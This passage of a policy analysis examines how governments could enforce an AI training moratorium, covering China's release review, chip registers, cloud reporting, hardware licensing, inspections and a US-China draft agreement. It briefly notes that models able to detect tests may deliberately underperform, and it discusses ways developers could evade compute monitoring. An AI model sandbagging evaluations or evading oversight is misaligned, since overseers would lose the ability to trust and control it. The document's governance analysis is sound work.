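The rules also changed the product. Apple trained a language model for China with help from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The regulator cleared the iPhone version in July, but Alibaba did not expect users to get the features until December, so the last five months of the delay came after approval. The earlier wait may also have had causes other than the review, including Apple's search for a Chinese partner, though the CAC's advice encouraged that search.

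Other foreign companies that followed this advice have had an easier time. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that Mercedes-Benz built its Chinese voice assistant on a model from ByteDance, and Volvo used ByteDance's Doubao for customer questions. Siemens filed its own model through a Chinese subsidiary in December 2025. Review has influenced which models foreign companies use in China, but it doesn't shut those companies out.

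Chinese developers show much less sign of a delay. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Merits & Tree calls the world's largest open model. By the end of June, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress that summer in closing the gap with American leaders.

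A gap remains. In September, the phone maker Xiaomi cited a score of 44 for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kimi K3 was two months older, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap.

That gap in scores looks more like the result of a chip shortage than of the review, since Kimi K3 was already public when it trailed its American rivals. American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the best AI chips, which limits how large a model they can train and how many experiments they can run. A shortage of chips makes the finished model weaker, whereas a release review starts when a model is nearly finished and can leave a strong one unused while its developer waits for the CAC. Apple's long wait looks like an effect of the review, because Apple had already released its features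 elsewhere.

Review could still have slowed research indirectly. Engineers who spend months removing forbidden answers can't spend that time on new methods, and a company that launches late earns less money to put into research. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the rules. But it did keep advancing under them, so compulsory approval before release doesn't always halt an AI industry.

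Publishing a model's weights makes a release review even less like a moratorium. The Interim Measures regulate services to the mainland public and do not mention publishing weights. Once a company has published them, people abroad can run and modify the model without asking the CAC. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness the "secret sauce" that won Chinese companies users around the world, at some cost in revenue.

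### Could China turn the review on training?

China already has much of what it would need to enforce a moratorium. Local officials know who offers AI services, companies are used to documenting their training data, and officials can demand technical explanations. But the review begins when a company applies to launch a service. A laboratory that trained a model in secret would have no reason to apply, so officials would need another way to find it.

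The government would also have to change the law. One possible route is the draft ethics rules that the industry ministry and other departments published in August 2025. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains that AI projects on a specified list would need a second review, by experts, after passing an initial one. The list covered research and development on systems that merge people with machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems, and officials could change it as needed. If they added training runs above a certain size, those runs would need approval.

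In 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences went further and drafted a model AI law with a "negative list" of risky products. Companies would have needed a permit both to develop and to sell anything on the list. The draft had no legal force, but it shows that Chinese legal scholars had considered controlling development before the current debate about pacing. On 31 July 2026, China's main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a national AI law. The agency has not committed to permits for training.

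The most concrete new controls are on exports. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The Straits Times reports that the draft would restrict exports of core technology for models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. "Important data" is, roughly, data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

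The final list was not yet in force, but companies had to begin registering covered exports immediately. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which the ministry had required registration under a draft list, and thinks officials wanted better data before deciding what to license. The government could use the register to learn which companies have the most advanced models, but it might not learn of a model that its developer does not export.

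These controls may discourage some training indirectly. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the threshold. A company that can't easily sell such a model abroad has less reason to build it. The draft softens this effect for open-source technology by exempting whatever is already in the public domain and promising streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports.

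A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would "ensure that AI remains under human control" and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. American supporters of pacing use similar language. But under the Interim Measures, officials must also give development and security equal weight, and in July the Communist Party's Politburo called for wider use of AI throughout the economy. Chinese officials could probably build a permit system for training faster than Congress could, but their public statements give little reason to expect them to use it to stop China's leading companies.

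### Drugs, aircraft and models

American supporters of approval usually take their examples from other industries. In his June essay, Amodei cited cars and drugs as well as airliners, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug trials as well as sales. A company must submit its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. The company does not normally need permission to invent a molecule, because a molecule in a laboratory threatens few people. An AI model may already be dangerous before it leaves the developer, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so an "FDA for AI" that reviewed models only before public launch could act too late. The closest equivalent to the rule on human trials would be to require approval before internal deployment, or before a training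 run that might produce a dangerous model.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a developer must carry out certain experiments and the government bases its licence at least partly on the results. They found several problems with applying this to frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows enough about the possible harms to give them reliable probabilities, and responsibility is spread among many companies. They thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable.

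An AI product is hard to define for approval because developers constantly retrain their models and customers connect them to new tools. By contrast, every pill in a batch contains the same drug, and a manufacturer can't quietly change its formula after approval. China largely leaves companies to reassess important updates themselves. Requiring the government to review every small change would be safer in principle, but it would delay urgent fixes.

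Aircraft regulation may be a better guide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design and any major changes to it. It can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane while relying heavily on Boeing's own employees, so an approval process can look thorough and still miss a fatal fault. That is a good argument for independent testers, but aviation regulators also had decades of crash investigations to learn from, and AI regulators have very little comparable experience.

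### Sacks's case against a queue

Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects to all of these approaches. Freedom Bunker quotes remarks he made in August 2026, on a broadcast it does not name, about a proposal to copy FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He attributed the idea to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sacks called the proposed self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a new government agency that would test and approve AI models before release.

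He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for long waits. He predicted that models would have to wait for testing, that the delay would slow the country "horribly", and that China would win. He also said the FDA and the FAA take years to approve new products.

The worry about queues has some mathematics behind it. In the simplest model of a queue, an office can review μ applications a year and receives λ, with both the arrivals and the length of each review varying at random. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from application to decision is

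1 / (μ − λ)

years. An office that can review 24 models a year and receives 18 takes two months on average. If it receives 22, the average rises to six months, and at 23 it reaches a full year. Only five extra applications have made the process six times as long, although the office is still technically keeping up. If it receives more than 24 a year, the backlog grows indefinitely.

This is a serious problem for a badly funded agency, but it is easier to avoid if the law covers only frontier models, since few companies make them. Beijing's office halved its filing time while handling far more products than an American frontier regulator would probably see. However, its tests consist largely of checking answers to prepared questions. Testing whether a model can run a cyberattack or deceive its testers takes longer, and hiring more staff won't help if there is no test for them to run.

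Sacks is right that a new drug or aircraft usually takes years to reach the market, but companies spend much of that time on development and trials. The FDA aims to review a typical new drug application in about ten months, or six for a priority drug. Even ten months would be very long in AI, where a developer that takes six months to build each model would produce about 62 per cent fewer generations if it had to stop work during every review. If the developer could keep working and had to delay only the public release, it could finish another model before customers received the first.

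His second charge is regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A rich company can pay for months of tests more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic replies that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. That answers much of the objection, but a small company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival to the leaders.

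China's experience partly supports Sacks. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped draft the national standard that their own services have to meet. The shorter registration route also encourages small companies to build on an approved model, which makes them customers of its developer. Still, with 1,245 services listed, the market is hardly closed, and regulators may need leading companies' help to write technically sound tests. Regulators could reduce the risk of capture by publishing the tests' pass marks and letting independent experts set the questions.

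China makes companies wait for approval before they launch AI services, so it can't be an example of what happens without approval. But its review exempts research and mostly tests for forbidden content, so its success doesn't prove that the United States could sustain a much stricter system.

If an American rule delayed only public release, US developers would lose sales abroad but could keep their research lead. A compulsory gap between model generations would reduce that lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and the United States alone adopts a rule that reduces its number of new generations by 25 per cent. Each year, its companies would make only nine months' worth of their former progress, so their lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear after two years. With a 33 per cent reduction, it would disappear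 in about 18 months. Such a rule could therefore allow a limited period for safety work even if China did not join, but the United States would have to decide before the lead ran out whether to drop it.

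## Stopping training through chips, data centres and inspection

To enforce a moratorium, officials would have to find companies that train models without permission. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that hold them can use as much electricity as a town.

### How visible a run is

The time a run takes is

t = C / (n × s)

where C is the total computation in FLOP, n is the number of chips and s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 4 × 10^14 during training. Together, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

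| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 290 days |

A developer finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in a month would need billions of dollars' worth of chips and a very large grid connection or its own power station. For a 10^24 FLOP run, it could rent a small part of an ordinary data centre, or use just 100 chips if it could wait nine and a half months. A government that lowered its threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would therefore forbid more runs, but the newly forbidden ones would be much harder to spot. Faster chips and more efficient algorithms make detection harder still.

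The largest data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to monitor from outside how they are used. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that six completed buildings in Abilene, Texas, have a capacity of 618 megawatts. That could power about 440,000 H100s, which would finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 16 hours. An outsider couldn't tell whether the chips spent those 16 hours training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

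Officials therefore have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job similarly. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's declared work was what the developer claimed, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

### Counting chips

Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could count the chips as they leave. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry in which chipmakers would record what they produced and who bought it. Later owners would report each transfer, as people do when they sell a car.

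The United States is moving towards a limited version of this for exports. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and covered only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. A moratorium would also need a register of chips inside the United States, including those in California and Texas.

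Registering new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Some were smuggled and have no honest paperwork, and armed forces may refuse to declare theirs. If a country had a million H100s and its register missed just 1 per cent, the missing 10,000 could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month, provided somebody gathered them in one place.

### Reports from cloud providers

A developer can rent chips from a cloud provider instead of owning them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose requiring providers to check who their large customers are and what they intend to do, much as banks do. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have completed, but it may not know what the customer computed.

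Customer checks are already common in banking, and export controls are bringing them to AI. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of buying them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes the rule as a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to data centres that serve restricted countries. Nvidia has also begun asking cloud companies to guarantee that restricted customers won't use its chips remotely.

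These checks cover customers' nationality and location. To enforce a moratorium, officials would need to know the total computation each customer used, including American customers. A developer could still divide its work among several providers or rent through front companies, so somebody would have to combine the providers' reports and look for connections between customers. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it, so the law would have to separately require it to report its own use.

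### Watching power and buildings

Electricity companies know who has asked for a large connection, and a government can require applicants to disclose much more. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. The audit covers each project's financing, owners, expected power and water use, and any power plant on the site, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 per cent of 465 projects had responded by early November.

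Texas can compile a fairly complete list of planned sites in about three months, but the plans are unreliable. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the state's chief utility regulator expected that much of what they planned would never be built. Officials enforcing a moratorium would also need to find out which sites had been built and held chips.

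Satellite images can show a data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods. Power meters inside a data centre can show how hard the chips are working, but they are much less useful for telling what the chips are computing. Researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a given computing job should use. A training run of 10^24 FLOP might not stand out in the electricity use of a large commercial site.

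### Inspectors and records

Inspectors could check the chips in a building against the register, examine how operators have connected them, and interview staff. The basic arrangement has a precedent, as the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI inspectors would need different skills and access to valuable company secrets.

Surprise visits matter because chips are easy to move. The March text of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" on-site audits as one way to track chips, and Rehman objects that a company with advance warning could remove anything incriminating. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. Nvidia also plans its own physical checks after it ships chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties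 for customers who don't comply.

An inspector who counts every chip correctly still can't see what they computed last Tuesday. The report by Baker and colleagues includes a way to check this from records:

1. The developer keeps protected records of its code, its data and versions of the model that it saved during training.
2. Inspectors choose a short section of the run and repeat it on a small group of chips that both sides trust.
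3. If the result matches the next saved version, the record of that section is probably genuine.
4. Inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with the total that power meters and other sensors suggest the chips performed.

A government could use the same method to show foreign inspectors that it was obeying an agreement without handing over the models. But the method isn't ready. Researchers still need to learn how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool it, and somebody still has to build the trusted machines and sensors.

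Small measurement errors would also matter at very large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of its work, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough for a forbidden 10^25 FLOP training run every two months.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start much sooner because they need little new technology. Hundreds of people may know about a large run, but nobody knows how likely one of them is to report it. A government determined to cheat could choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

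Once officials find a forbidden run, they can stop it comparatively easily if they have the legal power. They can order the operator to stop and, if it refuses, cut the electricity. *The Closing Window* suggests that, as a last resort, governments could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips are off. This would be easier to check than any record of computation, but it would also stop businesses from using existing models.

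### Chips that report their location or limit their use

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. It estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

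In March, an industry group that includes Nvidia had called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but the November announcement makes his account more believable.

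Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is still far from able to enforce a moratorium. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it runs on customers' servers and is neither a built-in GPS device nor a remote off-switch. It can help auditors find a chip in Malaysia that should be in Singapore, but Nvidia has not presented it as a way to detect forbidden training.

Researchers have proposed hardware that would limit a run directly. The table gives the assessment that Al Ramiah and colleagues published in September 2025.

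| Mechanism | How it works | Estimated research time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down when it has used its allowance of computation, until somebody issues a new licence | Within a year, using firmware | Skilled users might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence |
| Fixed sets | Hardware or cabling limits how many chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | New methods let distant groups of chips train together |
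| Sealed FLOP caps | A supervising processor counts computation and stops the chip at a limit | Several years | A developer might divide a run into smaller tasks |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a model so that it works only on authorised hardware | One to five years | The original developer can still use the model |

The optimistic estimates cover only research, not the time needed to pass a law or replace millions of chips. Fixed sets, which limit data transfer between groups of chips, have also become less effective, because Google DeepMind researchers found a way to train across separate groups with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

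Offline licensing looks the most useful for a moratorium, because officials could stop a cluster by refusing to renew its licences. If each licence allowed an H100 10^21 operations, the chip would use them up in 29 days at full speed, so a government that stopped issuing licences could halt every busy chip within a month. But a simple counter can't show whether a chip is training a model or running an existing one for a hospital. Without another way to identify legitimate work, officials would shut that down too.

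Whoever controlled the licences could also shut down other people's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through the hardware. This would make abuse harder, though it might delay an urgent order.

### Checking research

If a moratorium stopped large training runs, researchers could still look for ways to get more capability from small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on such research, but leaves open exactly which research the ban should cover. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, and co-wrote the draft agreement that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

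Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of the methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in less than four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size worldwide.

The researchers may be easier to find. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people work on frontier development or could contribute to it. A secret team would also eventually want a bigger cluster, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce worldwide research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

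Watching researchers would be much less useful if AI models could do research themselves. A government with capable models and hidden chips would no longer need to recruit experts for a secret project. Watching AI models would raise fewer legal objections than watching people, but officials would have to find the models first.

#### Finding secret projects

Scher lists 28 measures, eight of them for finding or discouraging secret projects. He favours whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

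International inspectors might also need a warrant to enter a suspicious building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, and a similar right in an AI agreement might also go unused, particularly if governments feared retaliation.

Some of Scher's other suggestions are much weaker. For example, he suggests lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. At best, a suspicious result could prompt investigators to look for better evidence.

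#### Monitoring known laboratories

Twelve measures would apply to organisations, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that had declared themselves to inspectors. Some of these organisations would have to register research plans in advance or accept full-time auditors. The measures could also require several employees from different departments to sign statements that no forbidden work was taking place. These statements would cost little to collect, but they would be ineffective against a skilled and determined violator.

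Scher has more hope for automated code review. An AI tool would read a laboratory's code and experiment logs, then report suspected violations without showing inspectors the rest. The inspectors would need to know that the laboratory had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the tool. They could also test the laboratory's models for unexplained improvements, though models that can detect a test may deliberately perform below their ability.

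#### Watching what chips run

Five measures apply to chips that inspectors already monitor. The most promising is to review the code for large training runs and look for unfamiliar methods. Suppose a secret team discovers a better training method on eight chips and wants to use it on 10,000. If inspectors monitor every cluster of that size, the team will have to show them the method or disguise it. The review can't catch a team that has a large hidden cluster.

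Inspectors could also look for forbidden research in people's questions to AI models and the models' answers. Another option is to restrict chips to running approved models. Scher compares this to copy protection for films and software, which he notes has a poor record.

The remaining three measures aim to keep dangerous models, research methods and data from spreading. One would stop developers from building models that could automate AI research, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. Such a limit would be easier to check than a model's full abilities, but it could make permitted models worse at ordinary programming.

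Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify research limits. He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A system that scans every message at an AI company could expose trade secrets and identify employees who talk to journalists. The case for a research ban therefore depends partly on who can see the information monitors collect.

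### How governments could lose the option

A moratorium may become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He starts from a plan to gather large clusters into monitored data centres, forbid training above a threshold, and let people keep using existing models.

The plan depends on acting before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but running the finished model takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Once such a model existed, officials would have to monitor far smaller clusters than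 they would need to monitor just to detect training.

Barnett identifies several trends that make restraint harder. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across scattered clusters, and leading developers are trying to automate their own research. Public dependence on AI and the companies' political influence may also grow, which would make any restriction more expensive and less popular.

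He does not think all of this is permanent. Governments could still reduce company influence or strengthen weak enforcement. Recovering scattered chips would be difficult. It would be almost impossible to reverse the spread of better training methods or withdraw a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

He recommends five steps that governments could take without ordering a halt:

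1. Locate existing AI chips, fight smuggling, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
2. Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, partly by controlling exports of the equipment.
3. Fund ways to monitor chips that can withstand attacks by a hostile state.
4. Make developers report their models' abilities, incidents and hardware, and protect employees who expose violations.
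5. Begin exchanging information with other countries about data centres and AI capabilities, especially between the United States and China.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should prepare early. Since this argument would justify early action at almost any time, governments can't use it to decide when to begin a moratorium. It better supports cheap preparations such as a chip register, which would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

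Barnett's first step would make small users rent computing power, which would give the large cloud companies control of even more of it. Some of those companies also develop frontier models, and Barnett himself lists the growing influence of AI companies as an obstacle to restraint.

### Slowing the supply of chips and power

A government that can't monitor training may still be able to limit developers' access to what they need for it. Chip export controls are the main example. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Leaders in Congress have agreed to attach it to the defence bill. The Match Act would restrict the equipment that countries use to make their own chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

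These laws would slow the growth of foreign computing capacity, but a Chinese company could still use the chips it already has and find ways to use them better. The laws also wouldn't limit training in the United States, where developers might get more chips if manufacturers could sell fewer abroad.

Restrictions can slow the growth of data centres within a country. The Texas pause shows how they work, although it was intended to protect the grid, water supplies and household bills and was not an AI moratorium. On 3 August, Governor Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the main grid until an audit was complete. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that on 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, with no fixed end date.

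Texas's pause on connecting data centres to the grid had large gaps. It probably did not cover projects that generated all their own power, or projects in about 50 counties outside the main grid's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Environmental groups found that the state had cleared some related construction permits despite the September order. The permitting agency said it had suspended those permits and then closed its automated filing system.

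Work continued at sites already under way. Kern reports that Epoch AI estimated the last two buildings at Abilene began operating around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle had not confirmed it. The state resumed its permit reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the grid operator was due to publish its audit. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

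Abbott had lost his bid for re-election two weeks earlier. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She wants it to last until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Developers could build in another state instead, so her moratorium might change where they train models more than how much they train.

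Even a national ban on new data centres, like the one Sanders proposed in March, would take a long time to affect frontier training. Suppose a developer already has 100,000 H100s and can't add any for a year. It could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run every 29 days, or spend the whole year on one run of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The ban would prevent only runs larger than that. A ban would be more useful alongside a moratorium on training, because it would limit how much extra compute developers had available when the moratorium ended.

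## Making a pause hold between the United States and China

Even a government that could find every forbidden training run at home would have no authority over runs abroad. Opponents of an American moratorium argue that it would hand the lead to China, and Trump agrees. He told CBS News in November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States "in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). He added that China has no guardrails. That is wrong about public AI services, which Chinese officials review before release, but nearly true of training.

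### How much of a lead there is to lose

The United States has a short lead over China in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses a newer figure of about seven months. Public comparisons can't include unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

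A short lead might still allow a longer pause. The economist Li Gan explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it gets closer. In the simplest version of his model, the follower's monthly progress is

a + δG

where G is the gap in capability, a is what the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

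T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and learning closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, so the lead looks like six months. By the time only 50 points remain, learning adds less than 7 points a month. Drawing level takes about 12 months in all.

Gan took the 12-month catch-up time, and the American lead of about six months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then worked backwards and calculated that the follower must get about 80 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than that, they would catch up sooner, and if they learned nothing from it they would need only six months.

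A leader that slows down without stopping can also make a catastrophe more likely. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader use older models for its AI research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposed. When he ignores the follower, the rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. When he includes a follower that races, the rule raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 87 per cent, because the follower learns less about safety and gets close to the leader when the models are most dangerous.

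This result assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the most advanced level in the model. If the second country's danger continues, the same rule slightly reduces the worldwide risk, from 99 to 97 per cent. A rule that limits capability research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power and gives 25 per cent to safety research does better in both cases. It reduces the worldwide risk to 41 per cent if the danger ends and 86 per cent if it continues. These percentages come from an invented scenario, but they illustrate why a domestic rule should not be judged only by its effect at home.

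The lost-lead objection is therefore strong against an American halt with no end date, but much weaker against one lasting a few months. Even on Gan's more generous figure, a one-year pause would use up the whole lead, so a longer one would need China to stop too. Even a pause by both countries might not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

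### A draft agreement to stop everyone

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to deal with this problem. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. At first, the two would be the only members of its executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has an awkward diplomatic position, so the draft suggests that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

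New training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the draft's ban at 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement would also ban further training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Without this rule, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

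Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The largest groups come first in the timetable because they could finish a forbidden run soonest:

| H100s in the group | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When officials would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
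| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that the chips run at their maximum rated speed, about two and a half times the speed an H100 usually reaches in training. The timetable also conflicts with the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to declare every group above the limit. Even two years may be too short for chips without accurate records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

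The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

#### Joining in stages

Nobody expects the two governments to sign all this at once. The draft includes a possible sequence:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
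2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and tell each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the safety and social problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. Countries develop superintelligence once they have solutions.

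The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But arms control is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Even if talks on AI took half as long, the training limits in the draft would probably be badly out of date before anyone signed it.

#### Countries that refuse or cheat

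Members would first pressure outsiders with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If a country still seemed to be developing superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Such action would have to be a proportionate last resort, and the other members would promise not to treat it as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

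A country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might well retaliate. The clause also applies to members that cheat, so the United States could in theory claim a right to bomb a Chinese data centre, and China an American one. Neither government seems likely to accept this, or to carry out the threat against a nuclear power.

The voting rules would also let each country block short-notice inspections on its own territory, because inspectors would need approval from both council members before entering a suspicious site. Each country could still watch the other with its own satellites and spies, but the agreement would be weakest when one suspected the other of cheating.

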